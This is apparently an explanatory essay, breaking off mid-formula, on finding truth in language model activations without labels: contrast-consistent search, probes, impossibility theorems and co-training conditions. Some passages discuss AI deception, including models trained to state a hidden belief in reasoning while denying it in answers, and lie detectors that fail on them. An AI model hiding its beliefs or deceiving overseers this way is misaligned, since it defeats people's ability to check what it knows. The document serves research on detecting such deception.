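# Do the classical conditions for learning without labels hold for truth in language model activations?

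## What does it mean to find truth in a language model without labels?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates those lists through a series of steps called layers. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. An activation is the list, or vector, of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position. In a large model, each vector has thousands of entries. Anyone running the model can read the exact value of every entry, but the values come without any explanation of what they represent.

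Tracking truth can help a language model predict text, even though its training objective doesn't include truth. Accurate statements tend to appear near other accurate statements, so a model that tracks whether a passage has been accurate so far will predict the rest of it better. Burns (2022), in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, gave this as a reason to expect capable models to compute something close to "this sentence is true" while producing their output. If they do, the activations should contain the result, and the problem is how to find it.

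### Probes and their scores

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and returns a guess about one property of the text. Most probes are linear. If φ(x) is the activation for a text x, a linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

where θ is a vector of weights, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text lies. The probe never sees the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the task to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

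According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to the truth of statements in 2023. To train a probe with labels, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs them through the model, fits θ and b on most of them and tests the probe on the rest. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) used 80% of the statements for fitting and 20% for testing, and found the highest accuracy in the middle layers of every model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that sorted unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some preprocessing.

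Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe puts on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking.

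Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5 it gets three of the five right, an accuracy of 60%. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the probe ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. The 60% accuracy understates how well the probe orders the statements, because a threshold of 0.7 would have given 80%.

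Neither number means much by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. Garg computed a floor from the input text alone for four influential probing studies, one of them about truth. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. A probe that scores high on one dataset can also do poorly on another. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their own test of the Azaria and Mitchell probes, which scored over 80% on common facts. When the dataset included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

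### Why do without human labels?

People can easily label a statement like "Paris is the capital of France", but their labels become unreliable on subjects where they are wrong or cannot tell what is true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that models trained on human judgement are known to copy human mistakes and to produce false claims that people rate highly. Both failures may get worse as the subject matter gets harder.

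Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described an extreme case in which a model predicts what a set of cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The model's internal prediction may well represent the tampering, but a person who labels outcomes from the footage will get them wrong, and a probe can fit those labels perfectly by learning what the person would conclude. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, start from the same worry that an advanced system may know far more about its environment than its developers or users do, and that it is especially hard to get the system to report honestly on things those people cannot observe.

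One response, called easy-to-hard generalisation, is to train on labelled easy questions in the hope that the result holds on hard ones that people cannot label. A more radical response is to use no labels at all. Its appeal comes from Burns's argument that there is no particular reason for a label-free method to treat questions that everybody can answer differently from those that nobody can, so success on the checkable questions is some evidence about the others. However, nobody will notice if the method fails on those other questions, because nobody can check the answers.

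### From one question to a contrast pair

Without labels, a method needs some other fact about truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used negation, since the answer to a clear yes-no question cannot be both yes and no. Appending each answer to "Are cats mammals?" gives a contrast pair, "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two is true, and a person can write the pair without knowing which. The model reads each text separately, and the researcher records the activation at its last token.

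These two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The second difference is probably larger. This is a serious problem because a probe that detected only the word "Yes" would give perfectly opposite answers on every pair without showing which text is true.

Burns and colleagues deal with this by centring the two groups separately. They average all the "Yes" activations to get μ⁺, average all the "No" activations to get μ⁻, and subtract:

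φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

As a toy example, suppose an activation had only two entries. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If half the questions have the answer yes, the "Yes" activations are (5, 1) and (5, −1) in equal numbers, so their mean is (5, 0). The mean of the "No" activations is likewise (−5, 0). Subtracting each group's mean removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", leaving (0, 1) for every true text and (0, −1) for every false one.

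That result depends on the balance of answers. If a share q of the questions has the answer yes, the mean of the "Yes" activations is (5, 2q − 1). After centring, the second entry is 2(1 − q) for a true "Yes" text and −2q for a false one. At q = 1 every "Yes" text lands on zero, so centring has removed the truth component along with the component for the word. Canavan and colleagues reran the method on Llama 3.1 models and saw roughly this effect. When the training set held only correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the label-free probes did significantly worse than with balanced data. With only incorrect solutions, however, they did at least as well as with balanced data. Real activations are evidently more complicated than the toy case, which cannot explain this second result.

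Centring also removes only the word's average effect. If "Yes" shifts the activation one way after a question about films and another way after a question about geography, some of its effect remains. Truth also need not be the largest difference left. A feature is *salient* if it accounts for much of the variation in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies an implicit assumption that, once centring removes the most salient difference within pairs, the next most salient one is knowledge.

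### The CCS loss and a simpler rival

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method Burns and colleagues introduced, fits a linear probe to the centred activations. The probe gives each pair two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training drives down a quantity called the loss, which for one pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and which CCS averages over all pairs. The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The confidence term, on the right, is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero, which rules out answering "fifty-fifty" to everything.

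Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. An uninformative probe that gives 0.5 to both has a consistency term of 0 and a confidence term of 0.25, so its loss is 0.25. Among probes that give every text the same value, the lowest loss is 0.20, at a value of 0.4. This is four times the first probe's loss.

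To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. Here the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". Burns and colleagues ran the search from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

The formula contains no labels and no term for truth. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05, so the search does not determine which end of its direction is true and which is false. Any other feature that flips between the two members of a pair can give an equally low loss.

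A simpler method does not use probabilities. For each pair, it takes the difference of the centred activations, c = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). The two texts are almost identical, so most of what they share cancels out. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, which is the unit vector w that maximises the variance of w · c over all pairs. Pairs with w · c above zero go into one group and pairs below zero into the other. In the toy case with balanced answers, the differences are (0, 2) for questions whose answer is yes and (0, −2) for the rest, so w lies along the second axis and the split is perfect. The method assumes that truth is the largest source of variation left in the differences.

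### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the principal-component method 70.1%. The models' own answers were correct 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that forced equal numbers of each answer. The researchers treated the 83.7% accuracy of a linear probe trained with labels as the ceiling.

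The result that attracted the most interest suggested that CCS can find correct answers in a model's activations even when the model's output is wrong. When a misleading prefix of absurd answers preceded the question, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues noted that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd answers may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy simply because they were unusual input.

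A larger qualification is that they used the test set's labels to decide which side of the probe meant "Yes". They took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which guarantees a score of at least 50%.

These models are small and old by today's standards, but CCS can also find accurate probes in a newer one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues ran CCS 100 times on Google's Gemma 3 27B. In 70 runs, the probe was at least 90% accurate on simple factual questions it had not been trained on. But when a long conversation came before the question, those 70 probes often did worse than chance, even on simple facts unrelated to the conversation.

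### Three things a probe might track

A probe with 90% accuracy could be tracking what is true, what the model represents as true, or what some person or group believes. These agree on most test questions. For example, cats are mammals, the claim appears many times in the model's training text, and almost everyone believes it. People also write the dataset's labels, so strictly speaking, accuracy measures agreement with those people.

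It is not obvious that a language model has beliefs in the ordinary sense, but "what the model takes to be so" can be taken to mean an internal distinction between true and false claims that the model uses in producing its output. This is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's account. The model can still classify a claim wrongly. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes belief as a state whose standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective but is still a belief. A probe that read the model's distinction perfectly would repeat all of the model's errors, so its accuracy would fall short of 100%.

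It is also hard to establish what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to repeat it without believing anything about the sky's color. A researcher already needs a kind of lie detector to tell these cases apart.

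Cooney and colleagues got around this in part by training 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. When the underlying models were prompted to lie, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

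People's beliefs are easiest to tell apart from the facts where people used to be wrong. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each figure and scored the statements with a truth probe, on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. The old errors scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that were accepted in the same era.

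The role-play training raised the probe's scores for the old errors by only 0.05, and Sturgeon and colleagues reasonably infer that playing a character changes what the model says far more than what it represents. But the same subtraction gives these falsehoods a score of about 0.38 before the training, and a probe that tracked only truth would have scored them near zero. One explanation is that the probe partly tracks what people have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track some other related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

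The answer that a situation calls for is another candidate. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a labelled probe on plain factual questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges with reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in probes fitted only on contexts where the model complies, because such fitting cannot separate truth from the prescribed answer, even when the activations still contain the truth in linear form.

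Label-free methods aim to find what the model takes to be true, because that would help where people cannot check the facts. Burns acknowledged that the 2022 experiments did not show that CCS could distinguish this from what a human would say. Burns guessed that the models of the time represented only what a human would say, and that more capable systems would have a separate feature for their own view. If so, success on the older models is little evidence that these methods can find a more capable model's own view.

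### Four conditions from classical machine learning

With n contrast pairs there are 2ⁿ ways to say which member of each pair is true. Twenty pairs already allow more than a million. A label-free method has to eliminate all but one of these by means of its constraints. An assignment of true and false that survives every constraint is a compatible labelling, and the method finds truth only if the true labelling is the sole survivor or if something further picks it out from the rest. Classical theorems on learning with few or no labels specify when this can happen, and they draw on four conditions:

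- The data come in several views, each sufficient in principle to determine the label, and these are independent given the label, meaning that to someone who knows the label, one view says nothing further about another.
- The boundary between the classes runs through a region with few data points, which is known as low-density separation.
- The label survives certain known transformations of the data, so a correct classifier must show invariance, giving the same answer before and after each of them.
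- There is an anchor, a labelled example or a known asymmetry that fixes which of several equally compatible labellings is the right one.

We test each of these separately below, after examining the one constraint CCS already imposes, the agreement between a statement and its negation.

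## Can agreement between a statement and its negation single out truth?

Unlabelled data can help only if the learner assumes something about how the right labels relate to the data. In *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Balcan and Blum express such assumptions as a number they call compatibility. The learner starts with a set of candidate classifiers and a function χ(f, x), which scores from 0 to 1 how well classifier f fits the assumption at example x. The compatibility of f is the average of χ(f, x) over the data. One minus this average is the "unlabelled error rate" of f, which the learner can estimate without any labels. For example, if the assumption is that the classes lie far apart, χ(f, x) could be 1 when x is more than some fixed distance from f's decision boundary, and 0 otherwise.

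The learner discards every classifier with a high unlabelled error rate and uses labels only to choose among the rest. In Balcan and Blum's simplest theorem, the number of labels that suffices grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers that remain. An assumption can therefore be correct without reducing this number. For example, if the data points fill a ball evenly, no boundary runs through a sparser region than any other, so a preference for sparse regions rules out no classifiers. Independent views, by contrast, can reduce the remaining classifiers to four labellings.

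CCS fits this scheme. Its loss for one pair never exceeds 2, so 1 − loss/2 is a valid compatibility score. Burns and colleagues expected truth to score well. They also argued that few other features in a language model were likely to satisfy the same consistency properties, which is a claim about how many labellings score well.

### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss by itself eliminates no labelling at all.

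For any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and answers every question q with h(q) (Theorem 1).

The proof sets p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The averaged answer is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h, as required.

Suppose h(q) is 1 when the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. The probe outputs "yes" for "Are cats mammals?", "yes" for "Do cows lay eggs?" and "no" for "Is Paris in France?". Two of the three answers are wrong, but the loss is zero on every pair.

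A probe for truth would probably not reach zero loss, since a model may be unsure of many claims. Theorem 2 covers this case, using a corrected loss. The original confidence term does not reward a probability near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

By Theorem 2, for any probe and any function g that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and answers each question with the value g assigns to it.

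The proof changes the original probe only on questions where it disagrees with g, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The consistency term is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, and the replacement only reverses the sign of that sum, so the term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same, because it depends on the four numbers p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the replacement only reorders them. But the averaged answer changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, so the probe gives the opposite answer unless p̃ is exactly 0.5.

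For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a corrected loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the answer "yes". Replacing them with 0.1 and 0.8 gives the same loss but the answer "no". Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the original loss unchanged, so it would prove the same result for that loss.

Therefore, no threshold on the loss can separate truth from other labellings, because every other labelling can achieve the same loss. The loss does penalise a probe that gives both members of a pair the same probability, but that only enforces the rule that exactly one member is true. For n pairs, all 2ⁿ labellings satisfy this rule.

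### How many labellings can a linear probe reach?

The probes in these proofs can depend on the question in any way and give any output, whereas the CCS probe must be linear in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the rival probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. If linear probes could express only a few labellings, the theorems would be a weak objection to CCS.

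A weight vector θ can assign many different sets of values to the activations. Suppose there are n pairs and each activation has d entries. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the centred "Yes" and "No" activations of pair i. Centring makes the u's sum to zero, and likewise the v's. Assume that the vectors are otherwise in general position, meaning that they satisfy no other linear relations except those forced by having only d dimensions. If 2n − 2 ≤ d, they span 2n − 2 dimensions, so θ can give the u's and the v's any values, chosen independently, as long as each set sums to zero.

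Suppose an arbitrary labelling answers "yes" to k of the questions and "no" to the other n − k, with at least one of each. We can choose θ so that θ · uᵢ is 1/k for every "yes" question and −1/(n − k) for every "no" question, and so that θ · vᵢ = −θ · uᵢ. Such a θ exists because both sets of values sum to zero. With the constant b set to zero, the two probabilities for each pair sum to exactly one. Multiplying θ by a large enough number brings them as close to 0 and 1 as we like, so the loss approaches zero.

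A linear probe can thus produce 2ⁿ − 2 labellings. It misses only "yes to everything" and "no to everything", because numbers that sum to zero cannot all be positive or all negative, and adding a constant b does not help. The earlier toy case, in which every answer was yes and centring removed truth, is an example of this.

Activations in Meta's Llama-2-7b have 4,096 entries, so the argument applies to datasets of up to 2,049 pairs. Datasets of that size are common in this field. Schouten and Bloem (2025) note in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the number of samples can easily be smaller than the number of dimensions.

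With more pairs, a linear probe can no longer reach every labelling. The classic result here is Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965. For m points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is

2 · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This equals 2ᵐ, the number of all labellings, when m is at most d. It equals exactly half of them when m = 2d, and the share goes to zero as m grows further.

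Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, extended the count to pairs of points that must receive the same label. CCS becomes a case of this after one change of sign. The probe has to put uᵢ and vᵢ on opposite sides of its boundary, which amounts to putting uᵢ and −vᵢ on the same side. For randomly oriented pairs, every labelling is reachable when n is at most d/2, and half of them are reachable at about

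n = 2d/(3 − 2Ψ)

where Ψ is the share of random boundaries through the origin that leave uᵢ and −vᵢ together. If uᵢ and vᵢ are unrelated, Ψ is one half, and the halfway point for d = 4,096 is 4,096 pairs. Over the full range of Ψ it lies between about 2,700 and 8,200. The two members of a contrast pair share nearly all their words, so their activations probably point in similar directions even after centring. That makes Ψ small and puts the halfway point near the lower end.

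Half of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ is 2⁴⁰⁹⁵, which is still enormous. When the two members of each pair are unrelated, the formula of Rotondo and colleagues implies that the expected number of reachable labellings drops below one only at around 18,600 pairs. Beyond that, random vectors would usually allow no consistent probe. A probe that is consistent on tens of thousands of pairs, or whose loss stays low on pairs it was not trained on, therefore reflects a real regularity in the activations. More data, with or without labels, can eliminate rival probes that are consistent only by chance.

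These numbers assume general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, argue that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. In their version of Cover's theorem, the halfway point for single points is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component of the data spans, however many entries each vector has. If centred activations spanned only 500 dimensions and were in general position within them, a linear probe could reach every mixed labelling for up to 251 pairs instead of 2,049. In practice, the accidental rivals may well run out with fewer pairs than the 4,096 entries suggest.

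### The exclusive-or argument

More data cannot rule out a rival to truth that the model represents systematically. A feature such as "mentions an animal" does not seem to be a rival, because both members of a contrast pair contain the same question. A probe for animals therefore gives both the same probability, and its loss on a pair cannot fall below 0.20.

The probe in Theorem 1 gives a high probability to a "Yes" text if the question mentions an animal, and to a "No" text if it does not. The probability is therefore high when exactly one of two features holds, "mentions an animal" or "ends in 'No'", which makes it an exclusive-or. Truth has the same form, because a text in a contrast pair is true when exactly one of "the right answer is yes" and "ends in 'No'" holds.

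Centring removes the effect of the final word but leaves the exclusive-or. Suppose each activation has three entries, one for each of the two features and one for their exclusive-or. An entry is 1 if what it represents holds and −1 if it does not. If half the questions mention an animal, the "Yes" activations average (−1, 0, 0) and the "No" activations average (1, 0, 0).

| Text | Ends in "No" | Mentions an animal | Exclusive-or | After centring |
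|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal question, "Yes" | −1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| Animal question, "No" | 1 | 1 | −1 | (0, 1, −1) |
| Other question, "Yes" | −1 | −1 | −1 | (0, −1, −1) |
| Other question, "No" | 1 | −1 | 1 | (0, −1, 1) |

Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives (0, 0, 2) for animal questions and (0, 0, −2) for the others. Centring removes the final-word feature and subtraction removes the animal feature, so only the exclusive-or remains. The principal-component method would sort these questions perfectly by whether they mention an animal, and so would CCS, with a loss near zero.

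All this requires the model to encode the exclusive-or along its own direction, which does not happen automatically. If a model encoded only the two basic features, each on its own axis, the four kinds of text would sit at the corners of a square. The exclusive-or groups diagonally opposite corners together, and no straight line can separate one pair from the other.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect the extra direction. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how a single layer can compute the logical "and" of every pair of its features with fewer neurons than pairs, provided that few features are active at once. The exclusive-or then follows by addition, since for features a and b with values 0 or 1, it equals a + b − 2(a and b).

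Networks can also learn something similar in training. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network to compute the "and" of every pair of its 100 inputs, 4,950 pairs in all. The network had 1,000 neurons, and three inputs were active at a time. In the circuit it learned, every neuron contributed to every output. Newgas notes that weighting the same neurons differently yields any other logical function of two inputs. A linear probe could therefore recover an exclusive-or that the network never uses.

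Schouten and Bloem found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2-7b's activations for statements about which country a city is in, some of them negated. One direction separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether the claim would be true without the "not", and the third separated negated from unnegated statements. Each of these features is the exclusive-or of the other two. This only partly supports the argument, because the truth of a negated sentence is obviously useful to a model.

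Combinations with no obvious use are more worrying. When Farquhar and colleagues inserted a random word into both statements in each pair, CCS often sorted the questions by that word. A linear probe could hardly do this with low loss unless the activations encoded the exclusive-or of the random word and the answer.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes to fix this by grouping the activations into clusters and centring each cluster separately. If one cluster holds all the animal questions, the exclusive-or within it depends only on the final word, so centring deletes it. However, the clusters have to follow the unwanted feature, because if they followed the right answers instead, centring would delete the truth feature.

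### Could inductive bias favour truth anyway?

A defender of CCS can accept both theorems and the exclusive-or argument and still expect the method to work, because a training procedure has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. If truth is the most prominent of the consistent features, CCS may find it even though a vast number of other features could have scored the same. Farquhar and colleagues accept that inductive bias determines which probe CCS learns and that the favoured feature could be knowledge, but they see no robust argument that it will be.

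Some evidence suggests that accidental exclusive-ors are harder to find than basic features. In a worked example by Newgas with four classes of neuron, recovering one of the basic inputs requires weights of magnitude at most 4, while recovering the exclusive-or requires weights as large as 13.3. A procedure that keeps weights small would find the basic input first. But truth in a contrast pair is itself an exclusive-or of the right answer and the final word, so a preference for basic features helps only if the model computes truth for use in its own processing and encodes it as strongly as a basic feature.

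Schouten and Bloem worked out where the bias of CCS comes from by training probes with each term of the loss separately. On five datasets where the full method did well, average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone, and between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone.

Their explanation is that a probe of fixed length can give confident answers only along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, the directions found with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component, where 1 would mean the same direction. The consistency term, by contrast, can be satisfied along a direction with hardly any variation, but the agreement is then uninformative because every probability is close to 0.5 and each pair sums to about one regardless.

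This supports the defenders in one respect, since the bias is real and often leads to truth. But it also means that the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, contributes little. Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing CCS with the principal-component method, which has no such term. The two methods agreed on more questions than their accuracies would predict if they were independent.

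Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary. Their method scores perpendicular directions by how strongly the two members of a pair take opposite values along them. On Amazon product reviews, one direction scores much higher than the rest. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the scores are more evenly spread. CCS was less reliable on the datasets with evenly spread scores. Researchers can use these scores to judge, without labels, whether a dataset contains several strong competing directions.

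We can't tell from the scores which direction is truth. COPA is a dataset of questions about causes and effects, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on it at the answer token. When Schouten and Bloem inspected the examples with the most extreme values along the highest-scoring direction, they found that it tracked sentiment, meaning whether the chosen answer described something bad or something good. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. Nobody had added sentiment to this dataset as a distraction; the answers already differed in sentiment as well as in plausibility.

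The appeal to inductive bias therefore gives up the original justification for CCS, which was a logical property that truth has on every question. It relies instead on the empirical claim that truth is the most prominent consistent feature in a particular model, at a particular layer, with a particular prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that adding an instruction to the prompt to interpret each question literally made label-free probes of Chinchilla 70B more accurate on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. High accuracy on questions that people can check is evidence that truth was prominent on those questions. Using the probe on other questions assumes that truth stays prominent, and consistency under negation gives no reason to expect this.

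Burns also suggested a more modest defence, that the features resembling truth may be few enough to list and examine one by one. If so, Balcan and Blum's logarithm would be small and a few labels might be enough to identify truth. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Separate features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting internet text, and each can be as consistent under negation as truth is.

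## Are there views of a statement that are independent given its truth?

A statement and its negation share so many features unrelated to truth that their consistency rules out very little. Agreement between two sources is more informative when they share nothing except the right answer. Co-training, a classical method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, relies on this idea. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced the method for classifying web pages and proved a theorem about when it works.

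### Two descriptions of a web page

Their task was to find the home pages of university courses. One view of a page is the words on it, and another is the words in links to it from other pages. With enough labels, either view should be sufficient to classify the page.

Blum and Mitchell trained one classifier on each view, starting with 12 labelled pages. In each round, each classifier chose the unlabelled page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and added them to a shared training set with its predictions as labels. After 30 rounds, the two classifiers combined had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

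In the mathematical model, each example is a pair (x₁, x₂), and there are two functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂) both equal the label on every example that can occur. This is not enough by itself. If the second view is a copy of the first, the two agree automatically and unlabelled examples may teach the learner nothing. Blum and Mitchell therefore add independence given the label. For any example (a, b) that can occur,

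Pr(x₁ = a | x₂ = b) = Pr(x₁ = a | f₂(x₂) = f₂(b))

and the same holds with the views exchanged. In words, someone who knows the label learns nothing more about one view by seeing the other.

### Why independence leaves only four labellings

We can show the effect of this condition with a graph that has a dot on the left for each value the first view can take, a dot on the right for each value of the second, and, for each example that can occur, a line joining its two values. Both ends of a line must have the same label, so all dots connected directly or through other dots must share a label. Such a group is called a component. A compatible labelling is any choice of true or false for each component.

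If the views are independent given the label, every true dot on the left occurs together with every true dot on the right, so all the true dots form one component and all the false dots another. This leaves 2² = 4 possible labellings: the right one, its negation, all true and all false. Knowing that both classes occur eliminates the last two, and a single label is then enough to distinguish the right labelling from its negation. If each view has N equally likely values, half of them true, there are N²/2 possible examples, but the learner needs only on the order of N log N examples to connect both components.

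In their main theorem, Blum and Mitchell prove that a learner can find the right labelling efficiently from unlabelled data alone if it starts with a weak predictor based on x₁. The predictor must label at least a share ε of the examples positive, and the probability that an example is truly positive must be at least ε higher among those examples than overall. The functions on the second view must also belong to a family that is learnable from randomly mislabelled data.

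The proof uses the weak predictor's guesses as labels for x₂. Suppose half of all statements are true, and the predictor calls half of them true and is right 55% of the time. It then mislabels 45% of the true statements and 45% of the false ones. Because the views are independent given truth, the predictor's errors within each group are unrelated to x₂. They weaken the correct pattern without favouring any wrong one, so a learner that sees only x₂ recovers f₂ given enough examples. In general, this requires the error rates on true and false statements to sum to less than one, and the conditions on the predictor guarantee a sum of at most 1 − 4ε².

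Without independence, the argument can fail completely. If 45% of the statements are about medicine, a predictor that is always wrong about medicine and always right about everything else is also right 55% of the time. But if the second view shows whether a statement is about medicine, a learner can reproduce all of the predictor's errors and still be right only 55% of the time.

Independence also makes agreement a measure of accuracy. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester showed in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that when two rules based on independent views agree, all the information they share must come through the label. They used this to bound each rule's error from unlabelled data, up to a relabelling of the classes. In the simplest case, with balanced classes and two rules that have the same accuracy a on both classes, the rules agree on a² + (1 − a)² of examples. Agreement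 of 82% then means an accuracy of 90%, or 10% if both rules have true and false reversed.

With three independent views, a researcher can estimate the error of each, as *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) shows, again without learning which class is which. To see how this works in the balanced case, write each rule's answer as +1 or −1 and let eᵢ be twice rule i's accuracy minus one. The average product of the answers of rules i and j is then eᵢeⱼ, which requires no labels to compute. Three rules with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 75% have average products of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and

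e₁² = (0.48 × 0.40)/0.30 = 0.64

so e₁ is 0.8 and the first rule's accuracy is 90%, as it should be. However, if all three rules track the same irrelevant property, every product is 1 and the formula gives each of them an accuracy of 100%.

Blum and Mitchell thought independence given the label was a reasonable starting point for web pages, because one person writes the page and another writes the link. They then remarked that their theorem shows why it is "not really so plausible after all". If only four labellings are compatible, the label is the only distinction that both views reveal. But a course page and the links to it also tend to reveal the same university and subject. Likewise, independence fails for statements if any property besides truth varies among the true statements and is visible in both views.

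### When both views reveal the topic

The more finely the shared information divides the data, the more labellings are compatible with it. Suppose statements cover ten equally common topics, half the statements on each topic are true, and both views reveal the topic. Then no line can connect a chemistry dot to a history dot. The true and false statements on each topic form separate components, making 20 components instead of 2. The number of compatible labellings rises from 4 to 2²⁰, just over a million, including some that are correct about chemistry but reversed about history.

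A label now settles only its own component. If component j contains a share Pⱼ of the data, Blum and Mitchell's formula for the probability that m random labels leave the next example undecided is

Σⱼ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ

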